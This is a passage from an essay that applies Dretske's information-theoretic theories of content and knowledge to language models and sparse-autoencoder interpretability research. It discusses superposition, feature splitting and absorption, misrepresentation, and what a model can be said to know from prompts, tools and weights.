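A layer may be wide enough to store a set of features but not to compute them. Micah Adler and Nir Shavit compared the widths needed for each in 2024, using on-or-off features such as "French" and "in capitals" and combinations such as "French and in capitals". A layer of width m can store a number of combinations exponential in m, provided only a few are ever active at once. But if a network of width m, with fixed depth and precision, must be able to compute any list of combinations, given suitable weights, the list can contain at most m²/log m of them, up to a constant factor. A network built for one particular list may need fewer neurons.

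It is less clear whether training produces networks that compute with overlapping features. In a 2025 experiment, Braun and colleagues trained a network of 50 neurons to apply the ReLU function to each of 100 sparse features, and it did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the task had accidentally included some linear mixing of the features, and that the advantage disappeared without it. In a third study, a network trained on the corrected task handled half of the features and dropped the others under the usual squared-error penalty. Under a fourth-power penalty, which punishes large errors more heavily, it spread each feature over five to seven neurons and handled all 100.

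A feature can also be readable even if training did not produce it. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that in suitable random one-layer networks, each pairwise combination of input features can be read by a weighted sum with a small error.

### Counting features without naming them

Nobody has a complete list of the features that a language model stores, but Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a way to estimate how many there are. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer, add up each entry's activations over a sample, and divide by the total for all entries to get the entry's share, pᵢ. The number of effective features is

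F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

H is Shannon's entropy, measured with natural logarithms. Four entries with equal shares count as four effective features. If their shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, like those of the letters in Shannon's example, they count as 2^1.75, or about 3.4. Bereska and colleagues divide F, the number of effective features, by the number of neurons and treat a result above one as superposition.

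To test the measure, they trained 100 toy models that squeezed 20 features into five neurons, with different degrees of sparsity. They calculated a reference value from each model's weights, then estimated it from an autoencoder's activations, as they would have to for a real network. The estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values.

Bereska and colleagues also followed a network as it learned addition modulo 53, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 53. Such networks often memorise their training examples and then, much later, suddenly begin to answer new ones correctly, a change called grokking. The number of effective features fell sharply at that transition. The researchers suggest that a compact rule had replaced memorised answers, though they describe the analysis as exploratory.

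Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes, sometimes increases superposition. This was surprising because Elhage and colleagues had suggested that interference makes networks vulnerable to such inputs, which implies that adversarial training should reduce superposition. On two-class tasks, the number of effective features rose to as much as twice its original value, while on ten-class tasks it fell by up to 60 per cent. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them.

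The count F depends on the autoencoder. When Bereska and colleagues used a weak penalty on activity, F kept growing as they enlarged the autoencoder. With a stronger penalty F levelled off, but they still recommend comparing only networks measured with the same settings. F is also a poor measure of how much information any one feature carries. A feature that is active on one token in a million adds almost nothing to F, yet its firing could carry nearly 20 bits about the token.

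### Whether the division into features is determinate

The discussion so far assumes that the directions of the features are known. In a trained network, researchers have to estimate them, usually with a sparse autoencoder, and different autoencoders divide the same activations into different features. This might mean that a correct division exists and the autoencoders recover it imperfectly, or that there is no single correct division.

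Several of the problems come from the autoencoder, which represents activations using a list of directions called a dictionary. Shi and colleagues report an example by Makelov and colleagues in which the data are two clusters of points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary with 1,000 random entries scores better on the training objective than the best dictionary with two entries. An autoencoder can therefore split a feature into many narrower ones that are not separate in the source.

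An autoencoder can also absorb one feature into another. Suppose a layer stores "French" and "the word *chien*" in perpendicular directions, each with a strength of one. On the word "chien", an accurate dictionary would activate both entries, for a total activity of two. A second dictionary could give the "chien" entry the sum of the two directions and leave the "French" entry inactive. It would reconstruct the activations equally well with a total activity of one, so the penalty on activity favours the second dictionary.

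Something like this happens in language models. In Gemma-2-2B, an entry for words that begin with S was inactive on the word "short", but an entry for "short" itself was active. When researchers switched off the "short" entry, the model's preference for the correct first letter fell sharply, while switching off any other entry had little effect.

The absorbed "French" entry still fires only on French tokens, so each firing carries the information that the token is French and, more specifically, that it is a French word other than "chien". The entry's new silence on "chien" doesn't affect whether its firings meet Dretske's condition, just as the language unit's silences didn't, but it lowers the mutual information between the entry and French.

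The number of entries an autoencoder may activate for each input also affects what it learns. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 50 known features with perpendicular directions, of which 11 were active on average. When they allowed an autoencoder only five active entries per input, it learned mixtures of features that tended to occur together. Its squared error was 2.73, while a dictionary made of the true features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit, so judging the dictionaries by reconstruction would have meant rejecting the correct one. They suggest that in a language model, an entry for French poetry might acquire a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

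With the limit set to 11, the autoencoder learned the true features exactly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the limit at which the dictionary's directions overlap least. In Gemma-2-2B, this limit coincided with the best results on probing tasks. Their results favour a determinate division when the source consists of separate features, but they assumed that this is true of a language model and did not observe it.

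The starting weights also affect which entries a dictionary learns. When Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 entries from different random seeds, 94 per cent of the entries in one had a counterpart in the other, though they counted directions up to about 46° apart as a match. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the entries that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable entries mostly respond to rare details of wording, but together they lie in a lower-dimensional space that does recur. This suggests that the space is a property of the network, while its division into single directions is partly arbitrary.

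Agreement between seeds would not be enough, because an autoencoder can score well without learning its directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders whose directions stayed random or close to their random starting points. These scored 0.87 on a test of how well a description predicts when an entry fires, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and 0.73 on a test that changes a model's behaviour by editing entries, against 0.72. Ordinary autoencoders were clearly better on another editing test, which required control of a known circuit in GPT-2. Their learned directions therefore have some value, but a convincing label for an entry is poor evidence that the network stores the feature it names.

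Even perfect data from a network might not settle how its activations divide into features. In some language models, for example, the directions for the months of the year form a circle. The circle could be a single two-dimensional feature, but Prieto and colleagues produced a similar one by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features.

We cannot use probability-one information or mutual information to choose between such descriptions, because both require us to specify a property first. The probability of French given a layer's activation vector, for example, does not depend on whether a dictionary has an entry for French. The indeterminacy becomes a problem when we assign contents to entries or units and call some of their firings errors. The language unit's 1,000 firings on Catalan tokens are interference if the preceding layer stores French and Catalan separately, but they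 are correct detections if that layer stores one feature that French tokens usually have and Catalan tokens occasionally have.

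## How information causes a belief, and how beliefs can be false

The language unit's 1,000 firings on Catalan tokens count as errors only if there is a standard that they fail to meet. Information in Dretske's sense cannot provide one, because a signal carries the information that a token is French only if the token is French. But a belief can have the content "this is French" and be false, as when somebody mistakes a Catalan sentence for French. Dretske therefore had to explain how a state could get its content from information and keep that content when the information is missing.

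### Content from lessons

Dretske (1981) begins his explanation of false belief with a map. A patch of blue ink on a map means there is water at the corresponding place, because map-makers use blue ink to carry that information. If a map-maker carelessly colours dry land blue, the patch still means water, so the map is wrong. The patch means water because it is a mark of a type that has that meaning.

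Dretske proposed that structures in the brain acquire their meanings through learning, since nobody assigns them. A teacher shows a child birds and other things and corrects the child's answers, until some structure in the child's brain responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. This structure is the same whatever the bird's colour or position, so it holds the information in digital form. Dretske admitted that he did not know how the brain does this. If the child later sees an airplane and says "bird", the child has a false belief, because the airplane has activated a structure that developed to carry information about birds.

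Suppose the language unit belongs to a model whose training text contained no Catalan. At the end of training, the unit fires on 9,000 of 10,000 French tokens and on nothing else, so a firing makes it certain that the token is French. We then run the model on our original million tokens, and the unit also fires on 1,000 Catalan tokens. On the 1981 account, training gave the unit the content "French", so its firings on Catalan are false.

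If the training text had contained the same mixture of languages as our original table and the unit had fired at the same rates, the account would not give this result. A firing would have made it only 0.9 probable that the token was French. The unit would never have carried the information that a token was French, so it could not have acquired that content by carrying it.

### When learning ends

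The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected in 1984 that no principled line separates the learning period from what comes after it. Under the theory, if an airplane activates the child's structure during the lessons, that counts against the structure's having the content "bird", while if it happens a week later, it counts as a false belief. But children's learning about birds has no definite end, and people go on correcting them for years.

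Fodor also argued that a clear line would not help, because the information the structure carries depends on what would have activated it as well as on what did. If an airplane would have activated it during the lessons, the structure was responding to "bird or airplane" all along, even though the teacher never showed the child an airplane.

A network's training has a definite end, when the engineers stop updating its weights. But they may stop because the money has run out, and they may start again a month later with fine-tuning, which is further training for a narrower purpose. If a unit fired on a Catalan token one step before training ended, the firing would help to show what the unit's content is, but the same firing just after training would be an error, even though the weights would be almost the same. The end of training seems too accidental to make that difference.

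Fodor's second argument can be turned into an experiment. If we freeze the model's weights at the end of its Catalan-free training and give it Catalan text, the unit fires on one token in ten. It would therefore have fired on Catalan at that point in training too, which supports "French or Catalan" as its content. A defender of the 1981 account could instead ask what would have happened if the training text had included Catalan. If firing on Catalan made the model's predictions worse, training would have tended to eliminate that firing, which supports "French". Asking this fits Dretske's emphasis on correction better, but it makes the unit's content depend on corrections that never took place.

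### The function of indicating

Dretske changed his account in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), where he writes of one condition indicating another. Like information, indication requires a probability of one, so it can't be false. But a state represents something only when it has the *function* of indicating it, and things can fail to perform their functions, so a representation can be false. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue that applies these ideas to research on networks, uses the standard example of the heart. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. Making a thumping noise is not its function, because the noise does not explain why animals with hearts survived.

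An engineer gives a thermostat's sensor the function of indicating temperature. On Dretske's account, an animal's internal states can acquire functions without a designer, through conditioning. Suppose a pigeon gets food for pecking a key, but only when a light is red. If some state in its brain occurs only when the light is red, training can connect that state to pecking, because pecking brings food only under the condition the state indicates. The state then has the function of indicating a red light. If a fault in the pigeon's brain later produces the state under a green light, the state misrepresents the light as red.

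This account relies less on when learning ends, because a state's content depends on what explains its connection to behaviour. But Dretske still required the state to indicate the condition during learning, which is a problem for the language unit. If the model trained on our original mixture, a firing indicated only "French or Catalan". Suppose again that later layers respond to a firing by raising the probability of French words, which helps on French tokens and hurts on Catalan ones. Training then strengthened the connection only because of the French tokens. But the unit never indicated French, so strictly it cannot have the function of indicating French. To give it that function, we would have to accept a weaker relation than indication, as Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao do in their definition of functional content.

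Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argued that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails to produce representation, although parts of the failure point towards a better theory. One difficulty is that a state can be useful without being reliable. For example, the monkeys' snake call is useful even though it is usually a false alarm.

### The coded knock

Information seems too abstract to cause anything, so Dretske also had to explain how it could cause a belief. In his example, you and a friend have agreed on a signal of three quick knocks, a pause and three more. The pattern of the knocks carries the information that your friend has arrived, while their loudness and pitch carry no information about who is there. If the pattern makes you believe that your friend has arrived, the information causes your belief. In general, the information that s is F causes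 a belief when the physical properties of the signal that carry this information produce the belief.

The knocks may also frighten a fly, rattle the windows and disturb the people upstairs. Any knocks about as loud would have done this, so the information doesn't cause these effects. Similarly, if any knock would have made you believe your friend was there, the knocking causes your belief but the information doesn't, and Dretske denies that you know your friend is there.

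This definition allows a physical event to do all the causing. Dretske grants that in the case of a knock, we could just name the pattern of knocks as the cause. Mentioning information is more useful when many different inputs have the same effect but share no obvious physical property. The language unit, for example, fires on thousands of French tokens that may have no letter in common. In a network, though, these inputs do share a physical property one step before the unit fires, because each token makes the unit's weighted sum positive.

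One might object that the pattern carries information only because of your earlier agreement. If your friend had told a burglar the code, the same knocks would produce the same belief without carrying the information. The agreement explains why you respond to this pattern, but it makes no difference to how these particular knocks affect you. Dretske's 1988 theory uses information to explain this kind of standing connection. Critics complained that it explains why a type of state came to cause a type of movement, but not what content contributes each time such a state causes such a movement. The same complaint applies to networks. Training explains why the weights connect a unit to French words, but on any one run the unit's effect depends only on the weights and activations.

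Information can cause a belief that does not itself carry the information. Dretske imagines a gullible man who will believe you if you tell him that there are three elephants in your backyard. If he sees the elephants, the information that they are there causes his belief. But his belief does not guarantee that there are elephants, since he would also have it if you had lied to him. So other people can't rely on what he tells them, even about things he has seen.

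### Turning the knock into an experiment

To test what causes a belief in Dretske's sense, we would vary the pattern of the knocks while keeping their loudness fixed, and then do the reverse. Researchers can run the same kind of test on a neural network, because they can edit its activations in the middle of a run.

Suppose a layer has two units. A French token gives the activation vector (3, 4), which has length 5. An ordinary English token gives (1.6, −1.2), which has length 2 and is perpendicular to the French vector. An English token in capitals gives (4, −3), which points the same way as the ordinary English vector but is as long as the French one. The direction carries the information that the token is French, but the length does not.

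Suppose two later parts of the network read this vector. Reader A calculates 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second, and is active when the result is above 1. Reader B is active when the vector's length is above 4.

| Vector | Direction | Length | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), a French token | French | 5 | active | active |
| (4, −3), direction changed | English | 5 | inactive | active |
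| (1.2, 1.6), length changed | French | 2 | active | inactive |

Both readers are active on the French token, but only Reader A's activity depends on the direction. The information that the token is French therefore causes A's activity but not B's. If a researcher's sample had no English in capitals, both readers would be active on the same tokens, and the researcher could distinguish them only through the edits.

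A third part of the network, active whenever A or B is, would resemble the gullible man. On a French token with the vector (1.2, 1.6), A alone makes it active, so the information that the token is French causes its activity. But it is also active on English in capitals, so its activity doesn't carry that information. It can also mislead an experimenter who changes the direction of a French token's vector (3, 4). The part remains active because B is still active, although A alone would have been enough before the change.

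Balcells and colleagues used much the same design when they edited belief states, and their edits did much more harm when they substituted an unrelated belief. The comparison corresponds to one between knocks that follow the agreed code and knocks that do not.

Jiang deleted random directions as a control, and this had almost no effect. Deleting the directions that linear probes could use greatly reduced accuracy, so the loss did not come simply from the amount of damage.

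The deletions do not show which property caused the loss, because a direction that carries information about French may also carry information about accented letters. The experimenter would have to separate the two, as Dretske separated water from oxygen. An edit may also produce an activation vector that no text would produce, in which case we learn little from the model's response about how it normally works.

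Board games make it easier to judge what an edit should do, because the rules determine which moves become legal when one square changes. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who have applied theories of content to language models, cite research on networks trained on board games as evidence that such networks encode positions in ways that affect their output.

### Learning without a past

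Experiments of this kind can show what a state does now, but on Dretske's accounts its content also depends on how it came to do that. If someone picked a network's weights at random and happened to get exactly those of a trained model, every edit would have the same effect in both networks, but on a historical theory only the trained one would have states with content.

In Donald Davidson's thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally creates Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person. Neither Swampman nor a language model evolved, so Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use his case to ask whether language models can have content. They favour Shea's answer that a new Swampman would have no settled contents, but would begin to acquire them once he learned from feedback and his successful behaviour became stable. On this view, learning can establish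 content, as evolution does in older theories, so a network needs no biological past.

Landau and Keren criticise the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which large models come to represent the world in the same way because there is one reality to represent. The evidence for it is that larger models are increasingly alike in which inputs they treat as similar. Landau and Keren object that this doesn't show whether a state means "horse" or "horse or cow at night". They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations, and that many of the reported effects disappeared once they allowed for this. Landau and Keren do not conclude that researchers have already shown what networks represent, and they recommend studying how later parts of a network use a state in a particular task.

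### Whether training gives states a function

Coelho Mollo and Millière make the most developed case that language models meet the learning condition. They ask whether the vectors in a model trained only on text are ever about dogs or uranium, or only about patterns in language. In the final version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), they set two conditions for a state to be about the world. The state must have suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

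For the first condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière, in the 2023 version of their paper, compare models with people who have never been near enriched uranium. These people can still think about it because what they have heard and read connects them to others who have dealt with it. A model trained on human writing adds another link to this chain.

Training a model only to predict text makes the second condition harder to meet. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* suggests that a model that continues a text with "the earth is flat" may be predicting the next tokens well, so it has made no mistake by the standard of its training, even though we would call the sentence false. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that predicting the next token seems to set a standard only within language.

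Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on fine-tuning with human feedback. People rank a model's answers by norms that usually include truthfulness. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and further training adjusts the language model to score well with it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives the language model the function of producing true statements, so when it produces a false one, it fails to perform that function. In their 2023 version they also appealed to examples in the prompt, which can set a temporary standard without changing any weights. In a later post, they suggest more tentatively that prediction alone may be enough in a board game, where tracking the board helps a model predict legal moves.

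Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, replies that a language model's selection history gets its connection to the world from the human raters. He thinks that theories based on function are credible because they explain animals selected for things like feeding and fleeing, and that they lose that credibility when the selection is for adequate language.

Suppose a model is trained to agree with raters who judge 1,000 factual claims and are right about 900. A model that endorses exactly the true claims agrees with the raters 900 times, while one that endorses whatever the raters believe agrees 1,000 times. Training therefore favours a state that tracks the raters' opinions over one that tracks the truth. However, a child whose teacher counts bats as birds would learn to apply "bird" to bats, and we would still say the child had a concept of something in the world. So this calculation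 casts more doubt on what content a state gets from training than on whether it gets any.

Cojocariu's objection is weaker for robots. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that when systems are trained on a combination of images, language and records of movement, training preserves at least some internal states because those states help the system act successfully. But they say that attaching a language model to a robot body would not by itself give the model's states new contents, because the states would have the same learning history as before.

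A reader commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post points out that engineers also tune an ordinary industrial controller until its internal states guide it to the right result, and asks what makes a language model different. Dretske's distinction between designed and learned functions gives a partial answer. The controller's engineers usually decide what each internal quantity should measure, whereas nobody decided that a particular unit in a language model should respond to French. People chose the standard of success, and training produced the states that met it.

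One could also try to explain error without history. A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* proposes that a "horse" state caused by a cow at night is mistaken only if it leads to bad predictions, such as confidently expecting to see a horse when someone turns on a light. If the prediction properly allows for a cow, the state may mean "horse or cow at night".

On this proposal, the content of the language unit depends on what the later layers predict. If they respond to a firing by giving French a probability of 0.9 and Catalan 0.1, they allow for Catalan, and the firing means "French or Catalan". If they give French 0.999, a firing on a Catalan token leads to a confident mistake. Training on next-token prediction rewards the first response when the text contains both languages in these proportions. So the better a model learns to allow for the unit's firings on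 Catalan, the fewer of those firings count as errors.

Functions acquired in training may not match any human category. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that a model's contents are partly or wholly alien, because its training and conditions of success are so unlike ours. For example, a unit's function might be to detect a group of texts that call for similar predictions, where the group includes some French texts and some Catalan ones. Its firings could then be true or false, but a researcher who sorted the texts only by language would misidentify which firings were errors.

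## What a language model knows on this account

A belief can be true by luck. Dretske counts a belief as knowledge only if the right information is responsible for it:

K knows that s is F if and only if K believes that s is F, and the information that s is F causes or causally sustains that belief.

Sustaining a belief means keeping it in place, so the definition also covers a belief that began as a guess. As with the coded knock, the properties of the signal that carry the information must be the ones that sustain the belief.

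Dretske restricted the definition to perceptual knowledge of facts that might have been otherwise, such as seeing that something is blue or that it is a dog. He didn't want to require justification, because someone who can see in good light that there is wine left in the bottle needs no reasons for believing it, and because he wanted to allow that a frog or a dog might know things. This is convenient for networks, because we can ask what a network knows without first asking whether it can defend its beliefs. But a language model's only input is tokens, so most of what people say it knows lies outside the cases he designed the definition for.

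### Twins, barns and lottery tickets

The traditional definition of knowledge was justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that a justified belief can be true by accident. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) describes one such case, in which John mistakes a dog in a field for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but he can't see it. His belief is true and justified, but he doesn't know that there is a sheep in the field.

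Dretske replies that a signal cannot carry false information, even though we can have good reasons for believing something false. The light from the dog carries no information about the hidden sheep, so information about the sheep did not cause John's belief. *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* therefore promised a way out of what *Knowledge and the regularity theory of information* (1990) calls a long-standing impasse.

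The account also has a plausible consequence for twins. Suppose you see Jimmy come through the door, and he has a twin, Johnny, who rarely comes home this early. If Johnny is a relevant possibility at all, you don't know that it is Jimmy. The language unit presents a similar case because it fires on Catalan as well as French. If a firing caused a model to believe that a token was French, that belief would not be knowledge, even when the token was one of the 9,000 French ones. A belief that the token was French or Catalan could be knowledge.

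In another standard case, Barney drives through a county full of barn facades and happens to look at a real barn. *Dretske's Account of Knowledge Against Some Epistemological Cases* supposes that there are nine facades and one real barn. The probability of a barn, given what Barney sees, is then 1/10, so he does not know that he is looking at one. He would know if he already knew which nine were facades. The result depends on which area we count, since facades in a distant county would presumably not matter.

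On Dretske's account, a true belief can be highly probable without being knowledge. Before a fair draw with a million tickets, somebody could believe of each of the 999,999 losing tickets that it will lose. Each of these beliefs is true and has a probability of 0.999999, but he denies that any of them is knowledge, because a little equivocation remains for each ticket.

One objection concerns the word "causes". Jäger (2004), in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure*, reports a case in the style of Alvin Plantinga, in which a signal sets off an instrument that stimulates the brain directly and so produces the belief. The information causes a true belief, but in the wrong way. Such routes are harder to exclude for a network. A researcher could attach a perfect French detector that writes a "French" state into the model's activations, and it is unclear why that route should count for less than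 one produced by training.

### Knowing what follows

Most philosophers accept closure, the principle that if you know one thing, know that it entails another, and believe the second on that basis, you know the second too. Dretske rejected this principle. He thought that we can see that there are cookies in a jar, but not that there is a material world, although the first entails the second. Dretske did not want ordinary empirical knowledge to settle the question of scepticism, as Shackel (2006) explains in *Shutting Dretske's door*.

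Jäger argues that the definition of information forces Dretske to accept closure. Suppose the signal is the look of an animal in a zoo, and it carries the information that the animal is a zebra.

1. Given the signal, the probability that it is a zebra is 1.
2. A zebra is not a painted mule, so given the signal, the probability that it is not a painted mule is also 1.
3. Dretske takes scepticism seriously, so before the signal this probability was less than 1.
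4. The signal therefore carries the information that the animal is not a painted mule.

If a visitor infers that the zebra is not a painted mule, this signal helped to cause her belief, so she knows it just by looking. In *Information, Closure, and Knowledge*, Baumann (2006) summarises the dilemma: Dretske must either accept closure, and with it scepticism, or give up the information-theoretic account. Jäger adds that Dretske agreed the arguments were on target but was fairly optimistic about repairing the theory.

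Steps 1 and 3 seem to conflict. A well-painted mule would look just like a zebra. If one in a thousand animals that look like zebras is a painted mule, the probability of a zebra given the look is 0.999, and step 1 is false. To keep step 1, we must give painted mules a probability of zero from the start, as Dretske does with anything that channel conditions exclude. But then it was certain before the visitor looked that the animal wasn't a painted mule, and a signal can't carry information that was already certain. So she knows that the animal is a zebra but has no information that it isn't a painted mule.

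Mattingly (2023), in *The Information-Theoretic Account of Knowledge, Closure and the KK Thesis*, reaches a similar result about scepticism. If scepticism is false, we can have a great deal of empirical knowledge, but we cannot know that scepticism is false. He still holds that Dretske's account obeys closure. In his view, arguments to the contrary rely on the KK thesis (that whoever knows something also knows that she knows it), which fails on that account.

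### Whether a model has beliefs to begin with

On this definition, a model without beliefs knows nothing. The other condition, carrying information, is easier to meet. Othello-GPT's hidden states almost surely identify the moves, and the moves determine the board, so even by Dretske's standard a hidden state carries the position of every piece.

A probe might itself work out the board from the moves, so Goldstein and Levinstein also rely on experiments that edit the model's activations. When researchers edited the activations for a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. Beliefs also require stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for these suggestive but inconclusive, since it comes largely from games. The cases that follow concern whether information caused a state in the model, assuming that the state is a belief with the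 right content.

### A fact in the prompt

Suppose a user pastes in an email that says a meeting is on Thursday, and asks the model when the meeting is. The chain runs from the arrangement of the meeting to the email's writer, the email, the tokens, the model's hidden state, its belief and its answer.

The links inside the computer are the most reliable. If working hardware is treated as a channel condition, copying the email and dividing it into tokens introduce no errors, and the hidden state almost surely identifies the prompt. The model can therefore know that the email says Thursday, and such knowledge is the closest a language model comes to perception. But the belief must depend on the right words, because a state that responded to "Thursday" anywhere in the prompt would also respond to "Friday, not Thursday".

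Whether the model knows that the meeting *is* on Thursday depends on the writer. If writers give the wrong day in one email in fifty, the probability that the meeting is on Thursday is only 0.98, so the model doesn't know. An organiser whose email sets the day cannot make this mistake. Ambiguity can also prevent the model from knowing the day. If somebody writes on a Tuesday that the meeting is "next Thursday", it may be two days away or nine, and no layer can recover which day the writer meant unless the rest of the prompt settles it.

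Random sampling adds equivocation at the last link. Suppose the five weekdays are equally common, and the model gives a probability of 0.96 to the day in the email and 0.01 to each of the others. A reader who sees only the answer "Thursday" can be 96 per cent sure that the email said Thursday, and about 94 per cent sure that the meeting is on Thursday. Sampling happens after the model has formed its belief, so the model can know what the email says while the reader of its answer does not.

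### A reading from a tool

Many language models can use outside tools such as search engines and sensors. Suppose a model that manages a greenhouse requests the temperature and receives "31 °C". This is like looking at a fuel gauge, and Dretske accepted that a driver could see from the gauge that he was almost out of petrol.

The first link runs from the air to the sensor. As with Suppes's pressure gauge, the reading can carry the information that the temperature is within some range only if the sensor's error has a maximum. If a working sensor is never wrong by more than one degree, a reading of 31 °C carries the information that the temperature is between 30 and 32 °C.

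The next link is the program that passes on the reading. Suppose it repeats the last reading whenever the sensor goes offline, and that this happens in ordinary use. The number 31 might then be hours old, so it carries no information about the present temperature. If the program also reports the time of the reading, the number and the time together carry the information again. But the model has to use the time. If it would have formed the same belief from yesterday's reading, the reported time plays no part in causing the belief. And if the model made up a number without calling the tool, nothing would connect its belief to the greenhouse.

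We also have to decide which kinds of interference to ignore. We could ignore tampering with a sensor in a locked greenhouse, but false text on a web page that anyone can edit is too common to ignore. If the sensor's error is limited, the model receives and uses the time of the reading, and we exclude tampering, then every link from the air in the greenhouse to the model's belief has a probability of one. This makes a tool reading the clearest candidate for knowledge of the world beyond the text.

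### A fact in the weights

A model that answers "Canberra" when someone asks for the capital of Australia relies on weights adjusted during training on many texts. The fact influenced what people wrote, their texts shaped the weights, and the weights and the question together produce the activations that lead to the answer.

Even before training begins, the texts leave some equivocation about the facts. Suppose Australia's capital is either Canberra or Sydney, the two are equally likely beforehand, and each text names the right one with a probability of 0.9. If ten independent texts say Canberra, the odds in its favour are 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. If the other nine are copies of the first, the odds are only 9 to 1. Even odds of 3.5 billion to 1 fall short of the certainty that this account requires for knowledge, as the example of the lottery ticket that is almost sure to lose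 showed.

A defender of Dretske can say that some errors are irrelevant, not just improbable. Thousands of writers with separate access to the facts could all be wrong about a capital city only if something extraordinary had happened, comparable to Dretske's example of a normal adult who hallucinates an entire football game. We might treat the absence of such events as a channel condition. We couldn't do the same for errors about a minor politician's birthday that a hundred websites had copied from one page, because such mistakes are common.

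A trained model's weights are also fixed. If Australia moved its capital tomorrow, the same question would still produce the same activations. Because the activations for a given question cannot vary with the fact, we have to ask how the weights would have differed if the world had been different during training. We cannot answer that by counting firings over a million tokens. The weights carry no reliable information about what has changed since training, such as which club a footballer plays for.

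Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, discusses evidence about how models store such facts. She applies Martin Davies's notion of tacit knowledge, which he proposed in 1990 for rules that guide a system without being written down in it. Tacit knowledge requires, first, that the system's inputs and outputs have meanings. Second, all answers about the same fact must share one internal cause, a "causal common factor". A system that had merely memorised its answers would have a separate cause for each wording. Third, inputs with similar meanings must share some property that leads the system to process them alike. Davies thought networks could not meet this last condition, because the same word produces different activations in different contexts. Budding argues that it is enough for similar inputs to have nearby vectors.

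Budding's main evidence comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 changed the weights of GPT-J, an early language model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change mostly carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts alone. After an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the method may not reliably show where a fact is stored. Budding therefore calls the evidence preliminary.

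On Dretske's definition, these experiments bear on belief more than on knowledge. The model that places the Eiffel Tower in Berlin may have a common factor behind all its answers about the tower, as it did before. Budding sets aside the question of whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge in any stronger sense.

The probabilities a model assigns to its answers don't show whether it knows them either. Fierro and colleagues mention a 2021 proposal to use a calibrated model's probabilities to separate knowledge from mere belief. A model is calibrated if, for example, nine in ten of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.9 are correct. But on Dretske's account, a probability of 0.99 is not enough for knowledge, just as someone with a lottery ticket doesn't know that it will lose. Calibration also describes groups of answers, so of two answers assigned 0.99, one may rest on thousands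 of independent reports and the other on a single page that others copied.

### Truths learned alongside falsehoods

A model's training text contains falsehoods as well as truths, and the model may absorb both, but this need not stop it from knowing other things. Dretske's gullible man still knows about the elephants he sees for himself. Similarly, a model that would believe anything a user typed could still know the temperature of a greenhouse from a sensor there.

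The defence is weaker for facts in the weights. The gullible man sees the elephants himself but only hears other people's stories, whereas a model acquires its true and false claims in the same way. Suppose that a model stores any claim that appears often enough in its training data, and that 980 of the 1,000 claims it has stored are true. Repetition then makes a claim only 0.98 probable, so on this account the model knows none of the 980 truths. Similarly, you don't know that your friend is at the door if any knock would have convinced you that it was your friend.

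Someone could describe the cause more narrowly, as repetition by independent writers who had access to the facts. If no falsehood spreads in that way, the property carries the information. The model must then respond to this property, and not just to how often a claim appears. Fierro and colleagues suggest using a linear probe to see whether a model distinguishes reliable from unreliable training data. But a successful probe would not show that the difference affected what the model stored. A better test would be to train two models on the same claims, repeated equally often, but attributed to reliable sources in one model's data and to unreliable sources in the other's. If both models ended up with the same beliefs, the reliability of the sources would have played no part in causing them.

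### Other definitions of knowledge

Fierro and colleagues adapt five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. The first defines knowledge as true belief, and requires the system to believe everything that follows from that belief and nothing that conflicts with it. The second defines it as justified true belief. The third treats knowledge as too basic to analyse, and they interpret this for a model as having the claim in a "knowledge bank". The fourth requires that the belief result from intellectual virtue, or from aiming at the truth. The fifth defines knowledge as a belief that leads to correct and relevant predictions.

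The same answer can count as knowledge under one of these definitions and not under another. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered that platypuses are mammals and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. It therefore fails the first definition. It passes the second, because it could explain correctly, step by step, why platypuses are mammals. It also passes the last, since "mammals do not lay eggs" is true in most cases. Dretske's definition requires neither consistency nor an explanation, only that the texts that taught the model about platypuses depended on what platypuses are.

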